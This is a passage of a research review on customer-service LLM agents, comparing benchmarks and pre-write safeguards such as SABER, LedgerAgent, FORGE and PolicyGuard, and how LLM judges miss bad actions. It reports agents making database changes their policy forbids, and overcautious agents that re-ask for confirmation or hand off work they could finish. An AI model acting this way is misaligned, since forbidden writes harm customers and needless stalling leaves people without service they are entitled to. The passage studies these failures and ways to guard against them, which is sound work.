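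In the other case, the agent has to file an alert about employees whose contracts expire before 31 December 2025. It looks up the dates correctly, but then treats 29 October as later than 31 December and leaves one person out. Its first attempt to create the alert fails with an error, so it calls the tool again. Someone counting write calls would find one too many and might blame the harmless retry for the failure.

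SABER's regression also includes no measure of task difficulty. Retail tasks with more writes in the answer key are harder and offer more chances to get the number of writes wrong, so differences between tasks may explain some of the link between write distance and failure.

### How often errors happen and what they cost

An odds ratio measures how strongly a mismatch predicts failure, not how often mismatches occur. An agent could make far more mistakes in its lookups than in its writes and still have the odds ratios in the table above.

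In Claude's airline results, one write mismatch lowers an 80% chance of success by about 66 percentage points, while one read mismatch lowers it by a little under 4. Read mismatches would have to be about 18 times as common as write mismatches to cause as many failures. Because other steps outnumber writes about five to one, each of those steps would have to go wrong three to four times as often as each write. That is quite possible, and the regression table does not contain the rates needed to rule it out.

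*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) assigns one main cause to each failed attempt in Thinkingbox, a simulation of business workflows. On average across the models, 79.9% of failures are tool-usage errors, in which the agent doesn't recover from an error message, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes carries on as if the action had worked. Another 10.3% are completed writes with the wrong result, 2.9% are missing writes, and the remaining 7.0% are incomplete or contradictory answers to the user.

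These shares are compatible with SABER's odds ratios. A completed wrong write can make the task fail nearly every time and still cause only a tenth of all failures, if agents get stuck on something else much more often. The largest category combines unsuccessful lookups with rejected writes, so it doesn't show how often lookups alone cause failure. The shares also differ considerably between models, with completed writes that had the wrong result accounting for 27.8% of failures for OpenAI's o3-pro.

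A controlled experiment comes closer to separating how often errors happen from how much harm they do. Wu and Lim (2026), in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, tested Jev, a model that picks an action from a list instead of writing text. In 240 decisions, the list included a tempting wrong action that would have been right if one fact had been different. In one version that action was a lookup, and in the other it was an irreversible write. The correct action, the number of options and how similarly they were worded stayed the same.

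Jev chose correctly in 84.2% of decisions when the tempting option was a lookup and 83.3% when it was a write, a difference well within chance. But its errors were more dangerous when the tempting option was a write. It committed to an irreversible action by mistake in 10.0% of those decisions, compared with 1.7% when the tempting option was a lookup. It wrongly put off acting in 5.8% of decisions with a tempting write and 12.5% with a tempting lookup.

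Jev only picks actions and holds no conversation, so these rates may not carry over to a full agent. Wu and Lim also ran a larger test with 1,440 decisions, and there the frequency of errors did vary with the kind of decision. Jev made 208 errors, 192 of them about whether it had enough authority or information to act. It made none in the 720 decisions about retrieving information, choosing an ordinary tool or continuing a workflow. Deciding whether to act may therefore be harder than looking things up, though the test did not compare whole customer-service episodes.

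The regression suggests that, under final-state scoring, the wrong number of writes is a strong sign that an episode failed, while the wrong number of lookups is a weak one. It doesn't show that agents are worse at writes. The result is useful to a company even if part of it follows from the scoring rule, because writes are few and software can recognize them by tool name and stop them before they take effect.

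### A safeguard before each write

The SABER safeguard works on this principle and needs no retraining. A main model chooses the actions, and lookups run unchecked. When the main model proposes a write, an auxiliary model describes the call in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it. The main model then uses the customer's answer to carry out or revise the write. The next action after the answer runs without another confirmation, which prevents an endless loop. According to Cuadron and colleagues, the customer has to confirm something in about one turn out of six.

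Before a database change, the auxiliary model also adds a short reminder of the relevant rules to the main model's reasoning. It divides the conversation history into blocks, summarizes them and passes on only those most relevant to the customer's latest message, so that the extra messages don't clutter a long conversation.

In the paper's illustration, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. Without the safeguard, the agent makes the change and says it cost only $100 more, and the customer replies that they wanted the change only if it was free. With the reminder alone, the agent follows the policy against changing the flight but cancels it instead, which the customer didn't want either. With the confirmation step, the customer learns about the planned cancellation before it happens and keeps the ticket.

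The team tested SABER on the original tasks and on τ-bench Verified, its own corrected version. Each cell gives the success rate without and with the safeguard, averaged over three runs:

| Tasks | Qwen3-Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 49.3% → 63.3% | 45.3% → 62.6% | 51.3% → 56.0% |
| Retail, original | 64.3% → 71.6% | 77.1% → 76.5% | 73.3% → 78.3% |
| Airline, corrected | 58.5% → 78.2% | 78.9% → 82.0% | 72.1% → 80.3% |
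| Retail, corrected | 66.9% → 77.7% | 81.4% → 83.0% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

The score rises in ten of the twelve cells, by as much as 19.7 points for Qwen3 on the corrected airline tasks. The gains are larger on the corrected tasks in only four of the six comparisons, although Cuadron and colleagues write that they are consistently larger. GPT-5's airline gain shrinks from 17.3 points to 3.1 on the corrected tasks. Perhaps the confirmation step mainly helped GPT-5 with ambiguous instructions, since a customer who has to approve a payment can also say which card to use.

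The gain also depends on the auxiliary model. Qwen3-Thinking gained only about 10 points on the corrected airline tasks when it served as its own auxiliary. The 19.7-point gain came from pairing it with Qwen3-Instruct, a related model without the long reasoning.

To find out which part of SABER helps, the team tested the reminder and the confirmation separately and together on Qwen3-Thinking. On the corrected airline tasks, the model's score rose from 58.0% to 68.0% with the reminder, 68.7% with the confirmation and 78.7% with both, so the combined gain was almost exactly the sum of the two separate gains. In retail, the reminder alone raised the score from 66.9% to 80.8% and the confirmation alone raised it to 80.5%, but both together raised it only to 77.7%. With 115 tasks and three runs, a gap of 3 points can easily arise by chance, so the combination may be no worse than either part.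 According to the paper, every version in this comparison trimmed the history, so the effect of trimming can't be separated out.

These gains don't prove that writes are the best place to intervene, because every version put the reminder and the confirmation before writes. A version with reminders before lookups would be a useful comparison. If an agent skips a lookup and then proposes the wrong write, SABER can only catch the mistake when the agent proposes the write.

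It is a little surprising that SABER's confirmation step helps so much, because τ-bench's policy already tells the agent to list the details of a change and wait for a "yes". One possible reason is that agents forget to ask, or ask about something slightly different from what they then enter, whereas SABER's question is based on the proposed call.

However, a customer can approve a write that is wrong. The simulated customer has a goal but hasn't seen the policy. In the 2024 episode where GPT-4o exchanged one item too early, the customer had authorized the exchange without knowing that the order allowed only one exchange. In the lamp episode, the customer accepted the agent's recommendation without checking the lamp's features.

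## Lookups skipped or forgotten before a database change

An agent can make a wrong database change because of a mistake several steps earlier. Suppose it cancels a basic economy ticket that the customer booked three days ago. It may never have looked up the reservation, or it may have seen the booking date, which should have ruled out the cancellation, and failed to use it. The database looks the same either way, so a test has to examine the agent's earlier calls to distinguish the two mistakes.

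### Tests that require the lookup

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, May 2026) describes a program that produces such tests automatically. The program turns a written manual and a list of tools into tasks with checks on the sequence of tool calls.

The program splits the manual into passages and picks a few, favoring those that refer to each other. A language model, GPT-5.4, then writes a request based on these passages and sets the facts of the case. In the paper's main example, an employee needs a monitor, and the monitor is in stock.

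Next, the language model writes the checks. Each one requires a call, forbids a call or sets the order of two calls. The manual in the example says a warehouse worker should fetch any item in stock, so the checks require `check_inventory` followed by `assign_warehouse_picker` and forbid `create_purchase_order`.

Since a language model wrote the checks, they may be wrong. The program therefore has the model write a separate formal description of the same passages, which lists what must be true before each tool call and what changes afterwards. The logic solver Z3 then searches for a sequence of up to 16 calls that passes the checks but violates the description. An early version of the monitor task required both calls but did not specify their order, and Z3 found a sequence that assigned the worker before checking the stock. The program added the missing rule. The program also searches for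 sequences that the description allows but a single check rejects, because such a check may be too strict.

After up to five rounds of repairs, Anand and colleagues dropped the tasks that still had conflicts and inspected the rest by hand. That left 285 tasks across six domains, including 132 tasks that use the policies and tools of τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom domains. In each task, the agent gets the manual and one written request. Grading doesn't require a language model.

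Six fairly small or inexpensive models attempted every task five times and failed 10,895 checks. In 58% of these failures, a required call was missing, and in another 18%, the agent never made the call that an ordering rule refers to. Only 2% were calls in the wrong order. So the agents mostly skipped lookups or entered the wrong arguments, which also counts as a missing call, and seldom looked things up too late. Nearly all of the calls most often missing were lookups, such as `get_item_details` in retail and `get_flight_status` in airline.

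Anand and colleagues also counted the attempts in which an agent made a write before any read. The table gives the percentage of such attempts for five of the six models:

| Domain | Qwen3.6 36B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma4 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.0 | 30.0 | 31.4 | 4.5 | 15.5 |
| Retail | 0.0 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Telecom | 20.0 | 34.2 | 20.0 | 38.1 | 40.6 |
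| Cabin safety | 38.1 | 65.1 | 56.5 | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (a doctor's job in a video game) | 29.8 | 62.8 | 19.1 | 25.1 | 69.8 |

The retail rates are low for every model, probably because the shop's rules start with looking up the customer's account. Some of the airline attempts may be less serious, because the paper lists `transfer_to_human_agents` as a write tool even though a transfer changes no record. If the table does the same, it counts an agent that immediately transfers the customer to a human as writing first.

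Qwen3.6 never wrote to the database before reading from it in airline or retail, and it was the best model in both. It averaged 4.13 reads in the retail attempts it passed, while the other models averaged between 1.84 and 2.56. Anand and colleagues attribute its success to consistently reading before writing, and they think smaller models could learn to do this through prompts or further training.

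That may be right, but the evidence is only a correlation. Nobody changed the habit while keeping the model the same, and Qwen3.6 may be better at many other things. Claude Haiku and Gemma4 also never wrote first in retail, yet they passed only about 29% of their attempts, while GPT-OSS wrote first more often than any other model there and passed 41.8%. In telecom, Gemma4 wrote first twice as often as GPT-OSS and still passed slightly more often, 53.5% against 48.4%.

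The scoring also accounts for part of the link between skipped lookups and failure. Many of the checks require lookups, so an agent that skips one fails even if it makes no wrong change. τ-bench's scoring has the opposite bias, because an agent can skip a lookup and still pass.

The comparison of 4.13 reads with 1.84 to 2.56 is also flawed because the models didn't pass the same mix of attempts. Some tasks are very easy. For example, one airline task asks which payment methods a customer has saved, and its only check is a single call to `get_user_details`. If a weaker model mostly passes retail tasks this easy, its passing attempts will contain few reads. Qwen3.6 solved at most one task per domain that no other model ever solved, but it may still have passed the harder tasks more often.

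Comparing attempts by the same model avoids some of these problems. *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (2026), a study of written rules added to an agent's prompt, reports that a model with 14 billion parameters made an average of 2.53 reads in successful retail attempts and 1.14 in failed ones. The resulting rule is to read the customer's profile, the order and any other record involved before every write, with a warning that fewer than two reads are probably too few. However, an attempt that ends early will have few reads whatever went wrong, and harder tasks may end early more often.

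Sometimes an agent looks up a customer but has no reason to search again. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) examines lookups that can return one matching customer and hide another. The newest models searched further only when the tool signaled that another record existed. Listing every match provides this signal, but it also shows the agent another customer's details. The paper's alternative is a lookup that withholds the candidates until the customer gives a detail, such as a street, that fits only one of them. In such cases, redesigning the tool may help more than telling the agent to be thorough.

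More lookups don't help if the agent ignores what they return. In one of MANTRA's retail tasks, a customer wants to swap one item in an order for another. Qwen3.6 finds the account and reads the order and both items. It leaves the database unchanged because the order can no longer be modified, and it passes all five attempts. Qwen3 8B and Gemma4 read the order, immediately call `modify_pending_order_items`, and fail all five.

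Anand and colleagues present this as a case of skipped lookups, and both models did skip the item lookups that the checks require. But both had opened the order, and an order's record includes its status, so they had probably already retrieved the fact that should have stopped them. Because their first call was a read, these attempts don't count as writes before lookup.

### A running record of what the agent has read

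An ordinary agent receives each lookup result as raw text in a growing conversation. When it later decides to change the database, it has to find the right order number, price or date again in that conversation. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, June 2026) proposes keeping these results in a separate record, the ledger, and checking every database change against it.

In one example, a customer named Chen Silva has received two tablets and wants to return the more expensive one, with the refund going to his credit card. The agent finds his account and reads his profile and all four of his orders.

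After each successful lookup, a program files the result under a fixed address. Silva's profile goes to `ledger.user` and the order with the tablets to `ledger.orders.#W9571698`. The ledger is a typed dictionary, so each address holds a record with named fields, such as the order's status or payment history. A developer decides once per domain where each tool's results go, and no language model writes or summarizes the entries. Failed calls and writes don't change the ledger, so it contains only what the database has returned. After a write, the agent must look the record up again to update the ledger.

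Before each model turn, the program adds the whole ledger to the prompt, alongside the conversation, the policy and the tool descriptions. The ledger shows that Silva's order, which includes a tablet for $989.70, was delivered and originally paid for with a gift card.

The agent nevertheless promises a refund to his Mastercard, and Silva agrees. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card in the customer's profile. When the model proposes the return, coded rules check the call against the ledger. The order belongs to Silva, has been delivered and contains the tablet, and the Mastercard is in his profile. But the order's payment history lists only the gift card, so the call fails the refund rule.

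A check of this kind can return "allow", which lets the call through; "revise", which removes the call and tells the model which rule it broke; or "block", which refuses the requested change. Silva's return gets "revise", the agent explains the problem, he accepts a refund to the gift card, and the second call goes through. SABER's confirmation question might not have prevented the mistake, since Silva had already approved the wrong refund.

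The example also shows that displaying the record doesn't always prevent errors. The gift card was in the ledger when the agent promised a refund to the Mastercard, and only the coded rule caught the error.

There are 28 such rules: 12 for retail, 10 for airline and 6 for telecom. Some of them also catch skipped lookups. For instance, an agent can add a flight to a reservation only if that flight appeared in an earlier search. If the evidence a rule requires is missing, the result is "revise", and the agent has to fetch the evidence. The rules can't do the lookup, and a missing record stops a write only if a rule requires that record.

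*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) also prompts the model to question its own proposed write, for example by checking whether returning an order now would block a later exchange, as it would in Mei Davis's task. Such a prompt can cover situations for which nobody has written a rule, but it depends on the judgment of the same model that proposed the write.

### Results with the ledger

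Uddin and colleagues tested six models: GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3-30B. The tasks came from τ²-bench and from a telehealth domain in a related benchmark, τ-Trait. Each agent attempted every task four times, with GPT-5-mini as the simulated customer. The table shows three of the models, with the ordinary agent's score before the arrow and LedgerAgent's after it, in percent:

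| Domain | Measure | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | pass^1 | 69.0 → 74.0 | 66.5 → 76.0 | 61.5 → 63.0 |
| | pass^4 | 44.0 → 52.0 | 40.0 → 56.0 | 36.0 → 40.0 |
| Retail (114 tasks) | pass^1 | 57.5 → 70.6 | 61.0 → 67.1 | 33.6 → 58.1 |
| | pass^4 | 24.6 → 41.2 | 26.3 → 35.1 | 7.0 → 21.1 |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | pass^1 | 90.8 → 76.5 | 80.3 → 75.9 | 81.8 → 74.8 |
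| | pass^4 | 71.9 → 64.0 | 50.9 → 62.3 | 53.5 → 58.8 |
| Telehealth (20 tasks) | pass^1 | 15.0 → 25.0 | 20.0 → 27.5 | 18.8 → 28.8 |
| | pass^4 | 10.0 → 15.8 | 15.8 → 10.0 | 5.0 → 15.0 |

Average pass^1 across the four domains rose by 3.4 to 7.3 points, and average pass^4 rose by 5.6 to 8.3. The two GPT models ran only in the airline and retail domains, where average pass^1 rose by 12.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 15.5 for GPT-5.2.

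LedgerAgent also beat IRMA, a method from Mishra and colleagues that repeats earlier messages and relevant rules to the agent. It solved 27.2% of single attempts, compared with 23.4% for IRMA, and scored 17.1% on pass^4, compared with 9.6%. The paper reports no extra token use for LedgerAgent, but states elsewhere that printing the ledger makes the prompt longer.

The tasks that need at least one write number 104 in retail, 26 in airline, 94 in telecom and 19 in telehealth. On these tasks, LedgerAgent did better than the ordinary agent on both pass^1 and pass^4. Nearly all retail tasks need a write, so the retail rows in the table roughly show the size of the gain. Uddin and colleagues say the method helps most on tasks that need a write. The domain scores only partly support this, because GLM-5 gained more in airline, where about half the tasks need a write, than in retail.

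It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the ledger and how much from the coded rules. The paper's introduction credits both and refers to ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time, but it gives no scores for either part alone. Telehealth comes closest to such a test because it had no coded rules. All three models' single-attempt success rates rose there by 7.5 to 10 percentage points. But telehealth had only 20 tasks, and a 10-point gain is eight more successes in 80 attempts, so this is weak evidence that the ledger helps by itself.

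In telecom, single-attempt success fell for all three models, with Kimi K2.5 dropping from 90.8% to 76.5%. The other two models became more consistent, so their pass^4 scores rose, but Kimi's fell. Uddin and colleagues don't explain Kimi's drop. They report a substantial improvement on telecom tasks that need a write, which is hard to reconcile with Kimi's score. A fall of 14.3 points is about 16 of the 114 tasks. Only 20 telecom tasks need no write, so Kimi would have had to lose most of those 20 if it did no worse on the rest. More likely, the reported improvement counts individual correct actions instead of solved tasks, or comes from the other models.

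The drop may occur because telecom customers change settings on their own phones. The ledger is updated only when the agent looks something up, so an entry can go out of date while the prompt still presents it as current. The ledger may also draw the agent's attention to the company's records when the fault is on the phone.

Third, the safeguard may make agents hesitate. In 98.7% of LedgerAgent's telecom failures, the agent left out a required action, typically granting a permission or transferring the customer. Across all four domains, missed actions made up 70.3% of failures and wrong arguments 20.4%. Retail agents often did the first lookups, agreed to change several items, then handed the customer to a human when a payment problem came up, although the policy offered a way to continue. There is no such breakdown for the ordinary agent, so these failures may have been just as common without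 the ledger.

### Reading a record correctly and choosing the wrong action

An agent that opens the right record and then makes a bad write may have misread the record, or understood it and chosen the wrong action. A success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures. Li, Krishnan and Padman tested them separately in October 2026 (*Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, 2026).

The study mainly covers what developers call System One models, which pick an answer from a list in a single step. It includes 14 of them, one of which is Jev, the model in Wu and Lim's experiment. It also includes three ordinary language models that also had to choose without reasoning first, and GPT-6.1, which does reason, as a reference.

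Each test case is a snapshot of a task in progress. The model chooses the next action from a list that includes every permitted action. Separate questions about the same snapshot ask it to state facts, such as the value of a field in a customer's record or whether the policy allows an action. The model answers each question without seeing its answers to the others. Of the 19,663 snapshots, 3,739 come from τ²-bench's airline and retail domains, and most of the rest come from text-based games and household simulations.

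On the τ²-bench snapshots, the six most accurate models answered every factual question correctly in 77% to 90% of the cases where they chose the wrong action. Across all domains, the range was 73% to 85%.

These shares are less damning than they sound, because a model that nearly always reads correctly will make most of its errors after correct reading, even if misreading is very harmful. Over the whole benchmark, Jev answered all the factual questions correctly in 83% of snapshots, and 73% of its errors fell on those snapshots. It chose wrongly in 38% of the snapshots where it missed a question, so misreading does make errors more likely, but it also chose wrongly in 21% of those where it answered every question correctly. Some of the errors in this second group may involve a fact that the questions didn't cover.

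A more direct test changed one field in a customer's record so that the policy required a different tool call. Four of the models, including Jev, answered every factual question correctly on all 374 edited snapshots. Yet in 83 cases that allowed a before-and-after comparison, they changed their call only 22% to 57% of the time. Another model, Eikos-27B, changed its call in 72% of cases and never did so when the edit was irrelevant.

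Li and colleagues then generated 1,200 snapshots in which the factual questions covered everything the model needed. Half used a refund policy and half a household procedure. Each had four rules in a fixed order, and the model had to apply the first one whose condition held. Jev chose the right action in 79.1% of cases when given the log of events and in all cases when given a plain list of the facts. Adding the current values of the relevant facts to the log raised its score to 97.4%, while adding irrelevant facts instead lowered it to 75.1%. When ordinary code applied the rules to Jev's factual answers, 99.6% of the actions were correct.

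This supports both parts of LedgerAgent, since collecting the facts in one place helps and letting code apply the rules helps more. It also suggests a weakness, because LedgerAgent prints every record the agent has opened, including those that don't matter for the next write, and irrelevant facts made Jev worse.

The results may not carry over to agents that reason before they act. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 92.8% of the generated snapshots, and it had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. In the other 60, it misread at least one fact, and a list of the model's own answers would repeat that mistake.

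GPT-6.1 also scored 70.9% on the τ²-bench snapshots, the lowest of the six strongest models, mainly because it was too cautious. Eikos-27B scored 84.3%. When the expected next step was a tool call, usually a database change the customer had just confirmed, GPT-6.1 messaged the customer again in 16.7% of cases and repeated a lookup in another 5.3%. These two errors made up 80% of its errors on such snapshots. The expected actions came from recorded successful conversations, so any other step counted as wrong, though an extra lookup or question would usually do no harm in a full episode.

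Repeated requests for confirmation cause harm when the agent never makes the change. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* describes a system that checks each database write before it happens. The system also prompts the agent to make the tool call if it asks again for confirmation of an action the customer has already approved.

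## Database changes that the policy forbids

A database change that the policy forbids is harder to correct than an unnecessary request for confirmation, after which the agent can still make the change in its next turn. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) counted these forbidden changes in 2,160 episodes of τ²-bench and compared several ways of detecting them.

The episodes cover all 50 airline tasks and 40 of the retail tasks. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, attempted each task three times under each of four conditions. One condition had no added checks, and the other three had increasingly strict checks before each write.

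### Four outcomes and one cancellation

Im sorted the episodes by two facts: whether the reference actions include a write, and whether the agent completed one.

| | Agent completed a write | Agent completed no write |
|---|---|---|
| Reference includes a write | Correct action | Missed action |
| Reference includes no write | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

A premature commitment is a database write that the policy forbids. A write that fails with an error doesn't count as completed. The label "correct action" also covers some mistakes, such as returning Mei Davis's office chair instead of her water bottle.

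In the study's main example, a customer asks the airline to cancel a reservation. The policy doesn't allow it, so the agent should refuse. GPT-4.1 mini calls `cancel_reservation` anyway, without establishing that any of the conditions for a cancellation holds, and the conversation ends politely. Three evaluators give three different results:

- The benchmark's own scoring fails the episode, because the final database contains a cancellation that the reference database doesn't.
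- A language-model judge, which reads the conversation and the tool calls but has neither the answer key nor the policy, passes it.
- A simple rule that compares the two facts in the table labels it a premature commitment.

A company with real customers has no answer key, so it often has to rely on a judge of the second kind.

### How often it happens, and why mostly at the airline

Without added checks, agents made database changes that the policy forbids in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%). The rate was 19.3% in airline episodes (58 of 300) and 0.8% in retail episodes (2 of 240). In airline episodes, the larger model's rate was only slightly lower than GPT-4.1 mini's, at 18.0% compared with 20.7%.

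Most of the gap between the domains probably comes from the tasks. Under Im's definition, a forbidden write can only happen in a task whose reference has no write. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) count the tasks in which the agent should refuse in *PolicyGuard*, and find 24 out of 50 in airline but only 7 out of 114 in retail. With 24 such tasks, Im's two agents had 144 airline episodes in which they could make a forbidden write, and they made one in about 40%. Im's 40 retail tasks may include only two or three refusals, or around 15 episodes. Two forbidden writes in around 15 episodes are too few to tell whether agents are more careful in retail.

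The airline and retail tools also enforce the rules differently. The airline policy warns the agent that the cancellation tool doesn't check the cancellation rules. The retail tools reject some forbidden changes themselves, such as an exchange after a return on the same order. Im doesn't count rejected calls.

The count also leaves out forbidden writes in tasks that require some other write, so the 0.8% doesn't mean that agents follow the shop's rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) translates each policy into several dozen rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. A program called FORGE checks each tool call against the rules and blocks any call that breaks one. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview attempted every airline and retail task four times with FORGE on.

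FORGE blocked 93 calls in 68 of 600 airline episodes (11%) and 153 calls in 131 of 1,368 retail episodes (10%). By this measure, the two domains are almost the same. The reasons for blocking were different, though:

| Airline | Blocked calls | Retail | Blocked calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation not eligible for cancellation | 42 | Product availability not checked | 29 |
| Bags the customer didn't request | 22 | Customer hasn't confirmed | 27 |
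| Insurance doesn't match the customer's wishes | 9 | Wrong destination for a refund | 24 |
| Compensation without the required checks or steps | 8 | Unchanged item in an exchange or modification | 20 |
| Overcharging for bags | 5 | Customer not authenticated | 18 |
| Flight change on a basic economy ticket | 3 | Order status doesn't allow the change | 15 |
| Membership level not checked | 2 | Further write to a locked order | 15 |
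| Other | 3 | Cancellation reason not from the customer | 11 |
| | | Problem with a gift card balance | 9 |
| | | Empty or unequal item lists | 7 |

Some calls broke more than one rule, so the columns add up to slightly more than 93 and 153. Not all blocked calls were writes, because the authentication rule also applies to most lookups.

Nearly half of the blocked airline tool calls were cancellations that the reservation didn't qualify for, as in Im's example. In retail, agents more often tried to make a change that the policy allows in principle, but skipped a step or entered the wrong details. Im's four outcomes can't capture most of these errors, because the task required a database change and the agent made one.

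### Judges that pass forbidden writes

To find out which evaluators were right, Im and a colleague labeled 120 episodes by hand. They saw the policy, the conversation and the writes, but not the answer key or any evaluator's verdict. They agreed in 75% of episodes on whether the agent's decision to write or not was correct, and they settled the rest by discussion. Their labels confirmed 11 forbidden writes.

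The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, passed all 11. It had read shortened transcripts, so Im repeated the test with complete ones and added two stronger models. The table also shows how many episodes each evaluator wrongly failed, out of the 55 that the annotators considered fully correct.

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
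| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

A judge without the policy has little chance of knowing that a cancellation is forbidden, so some of these misses are unsurprising. But the policy didn't help the two weaker models. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that reasons before it answers, was given the policy, it caught all 11 forbidden writes, as would a judge that failed every episode, but it also marked 40 of the 55 correct episodes as failures.

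The judges also read the simulated customer's instruction. In a case like the forbidden cancellation, the customer wants the change and gets it, so the judges may see the episode as a success.

Asking the same judge again doesn't solve the problem, because a judge can be consistent without being accurate. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of all episodes but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%.

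Eleven episodes are a small sample, and Im selected the 120 partly by how the evaluators disagreed, so judges may pass a different share of forbidden writes in general. The full set of 2,160 episodes shows a similar pattern: GPT-4.1 mini passed about 88% of the episodes that both the benchmark's scoring and the simple rule failed, though these include missed writes as well as forbidden ones.

### What the simple rule is told and what it can't see

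A rule that uses no language model caught all 11 forbidden writes, while the best judge without the policy caught only 5. The rule had an advantage, because it was given part of the answer key, namely whether a write was due. Im also counted an episode among the 11 only if the agent had made a write where the reference had none. The rule checks for exactly that, so it could not have missed any of them.

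The annotators found 53 episodes in which the agent made the wrong decision about a write. The rule caught 24 of these (the 11 forbidden writes and 13 missing ones), while the benchmark's own scoring caught 40. In 25 of the 29 episodes the rule missed, a write was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

Im suggests that companies could use the rule by specifying whether each type of request should lead to a write. This works for requests that always or never need one, but not for cancellations, where the right answer depends on the reservation. Someone would have to look up the booking date, cabin and insurance to decide whether a write was due, which is the task the agent got wrong.

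### Why Im's added checks made little difference

In the three conditions with added checks, GPT-4.1 mini reviewed each proposed write against the policy. Under the mildest condition, the program recorded any objection but let the write through. Under the second, the agent received the objection and could revise the call up to twice, but the last version went through even if the reviewer still objected. The strictest condition blocked the write and ended the episode if the revisions failed.

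Im compared the strictest checks with no checks by pairing attempts at the same task. In airline, GPT-4.1 mini made a forbidden write only without the checks in 11 pairs and only with them in 4. For GPT-4.1, the numbers were 9 and 9. Neither result is statistically significant. In retail, where there were almost no forbidden writes to prevent, the checks may have done harm. GPT-4.1 made the right decision about writing only without the checks in 17 pairs and only with them in 4, but this difference isn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

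One problem visible in the traces is that the reviewer read only a digest of the conversation. The digest held the last 20 messages, each cut off after 800 characters, and shrank to the last 8 messages if it was still longer than 6,000 characters. In one retail episode, the order's status came at character 950 of a lookup result, so the digest left it out. The reviewer rejected a valid order change five times, mostly because nothing confirmed that the order was pending. In another episode, the digest had dropped the messages in which the agent authenticated the customer. The reviewer rejected a valid cancellation and return three times, and the agent gave up.

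This problem was probably more common in retail, where 59.4% of tool results are longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5% in airline. But Im confirmed it in only these two episodes and did not rerun the experiment with a complete digest.

The digest also doesn't explain why the reviewer passed forbidden writes. Missing evidence makes a reviewer reject valid writes, but it should make forbidden writes harder to get through. Nearly all of the forbidden writes were in the airline domain, and the two traced episodes don't show why the reviewer passed so many of them. One likely reason is that the reviewer was GPT-4.1 mini, which also passed all 11 confirmed forbidden writes when it served as a judge with the policy.

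### What a check needs to know

Kang and colleagues divided the airline policy into 43 rules and judged that a program could check only 14 of them from the arguments of a database write alone. One of the 14 is the limit of five passengers per reservation. The other 29 depend on the conversation or on the result of an earlier lookup. They sorted the rules by hand, and three of the 29 are borderline, but the remaining 26 would still be a majority of the 43.

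All five cancellation rules are among the 29. A call to `cancel_reservation` identifies the reservation but doesn't include when the customer booked it or why they want to cancel.

Kang and colleagues also express this limit mathematically. Let A be the proposed call, let Y be 1 if it complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability that it complies, given both the call and everything that came before it. A check that sees only A produces an estimate g(A). Its smallest possible average squared error is

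$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}\left[(Y-g(A))^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid A)\right]$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the error added by ignoring the history. Suppose a set of cancellation calls are identical, but their histories make half of them clearly permitted and half clearly forbidden. Then p is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25. No check that ignores the history can do better than answering "50%" every time.

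PolicyGuard avoids this limit by giving a second language model the whole conversation, the policy and a generated checklist before each write to the database. The second model either approves the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. Kang and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the airline tasks. On the 24 tasks where the agent should refuse, pass^4 rose to 100% for all three agents, from 75% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini and 96% for Claude. On all 50 tasks, pass^4 rose by 12 points for GPT-5.4 and Gemini and by 6 for Claude.

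A further experiment tested whether the second model needed to see the conversation. In a version without the checklist, GPT-5.4 solved 26% of its attempts at tasks that need a write. When the second model could see the tool calls and their results but not the messages between agent and customer, GPT-5.4 solved none of its 104 attempts. The second model could not see that the customer had agreed to the change.

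PolicyGuard is strict, and with GPT-5.4 it blocked 44% of the attempted writes. Some of those blocks were probably unnecessary, since Im's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a strong model given the policy often flags correct behavior. But a block before the write does less damage than a wrong verdict afterwards, because the agent can get the missing confirmation or do the missing lookup and try again.

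FORGE also uses the history, including earlier lookups and the customer's messages, but applies coded rules to it, as LedgerAgent does with its ledger. On single attempts at airline tasks, the three agents averaged 81.5% with FORGE and 74.7% without it. GPT-5.2 improved by 14.5 points on these tasks, while Gemini fell by 1.5. On retail tasks, the average was 87.4% with FORGE and 86.3% without it. When FORGE blocked at least one call in an episode, the agent still completed the task 76.5% of the time in airline and 82.4% in retail.

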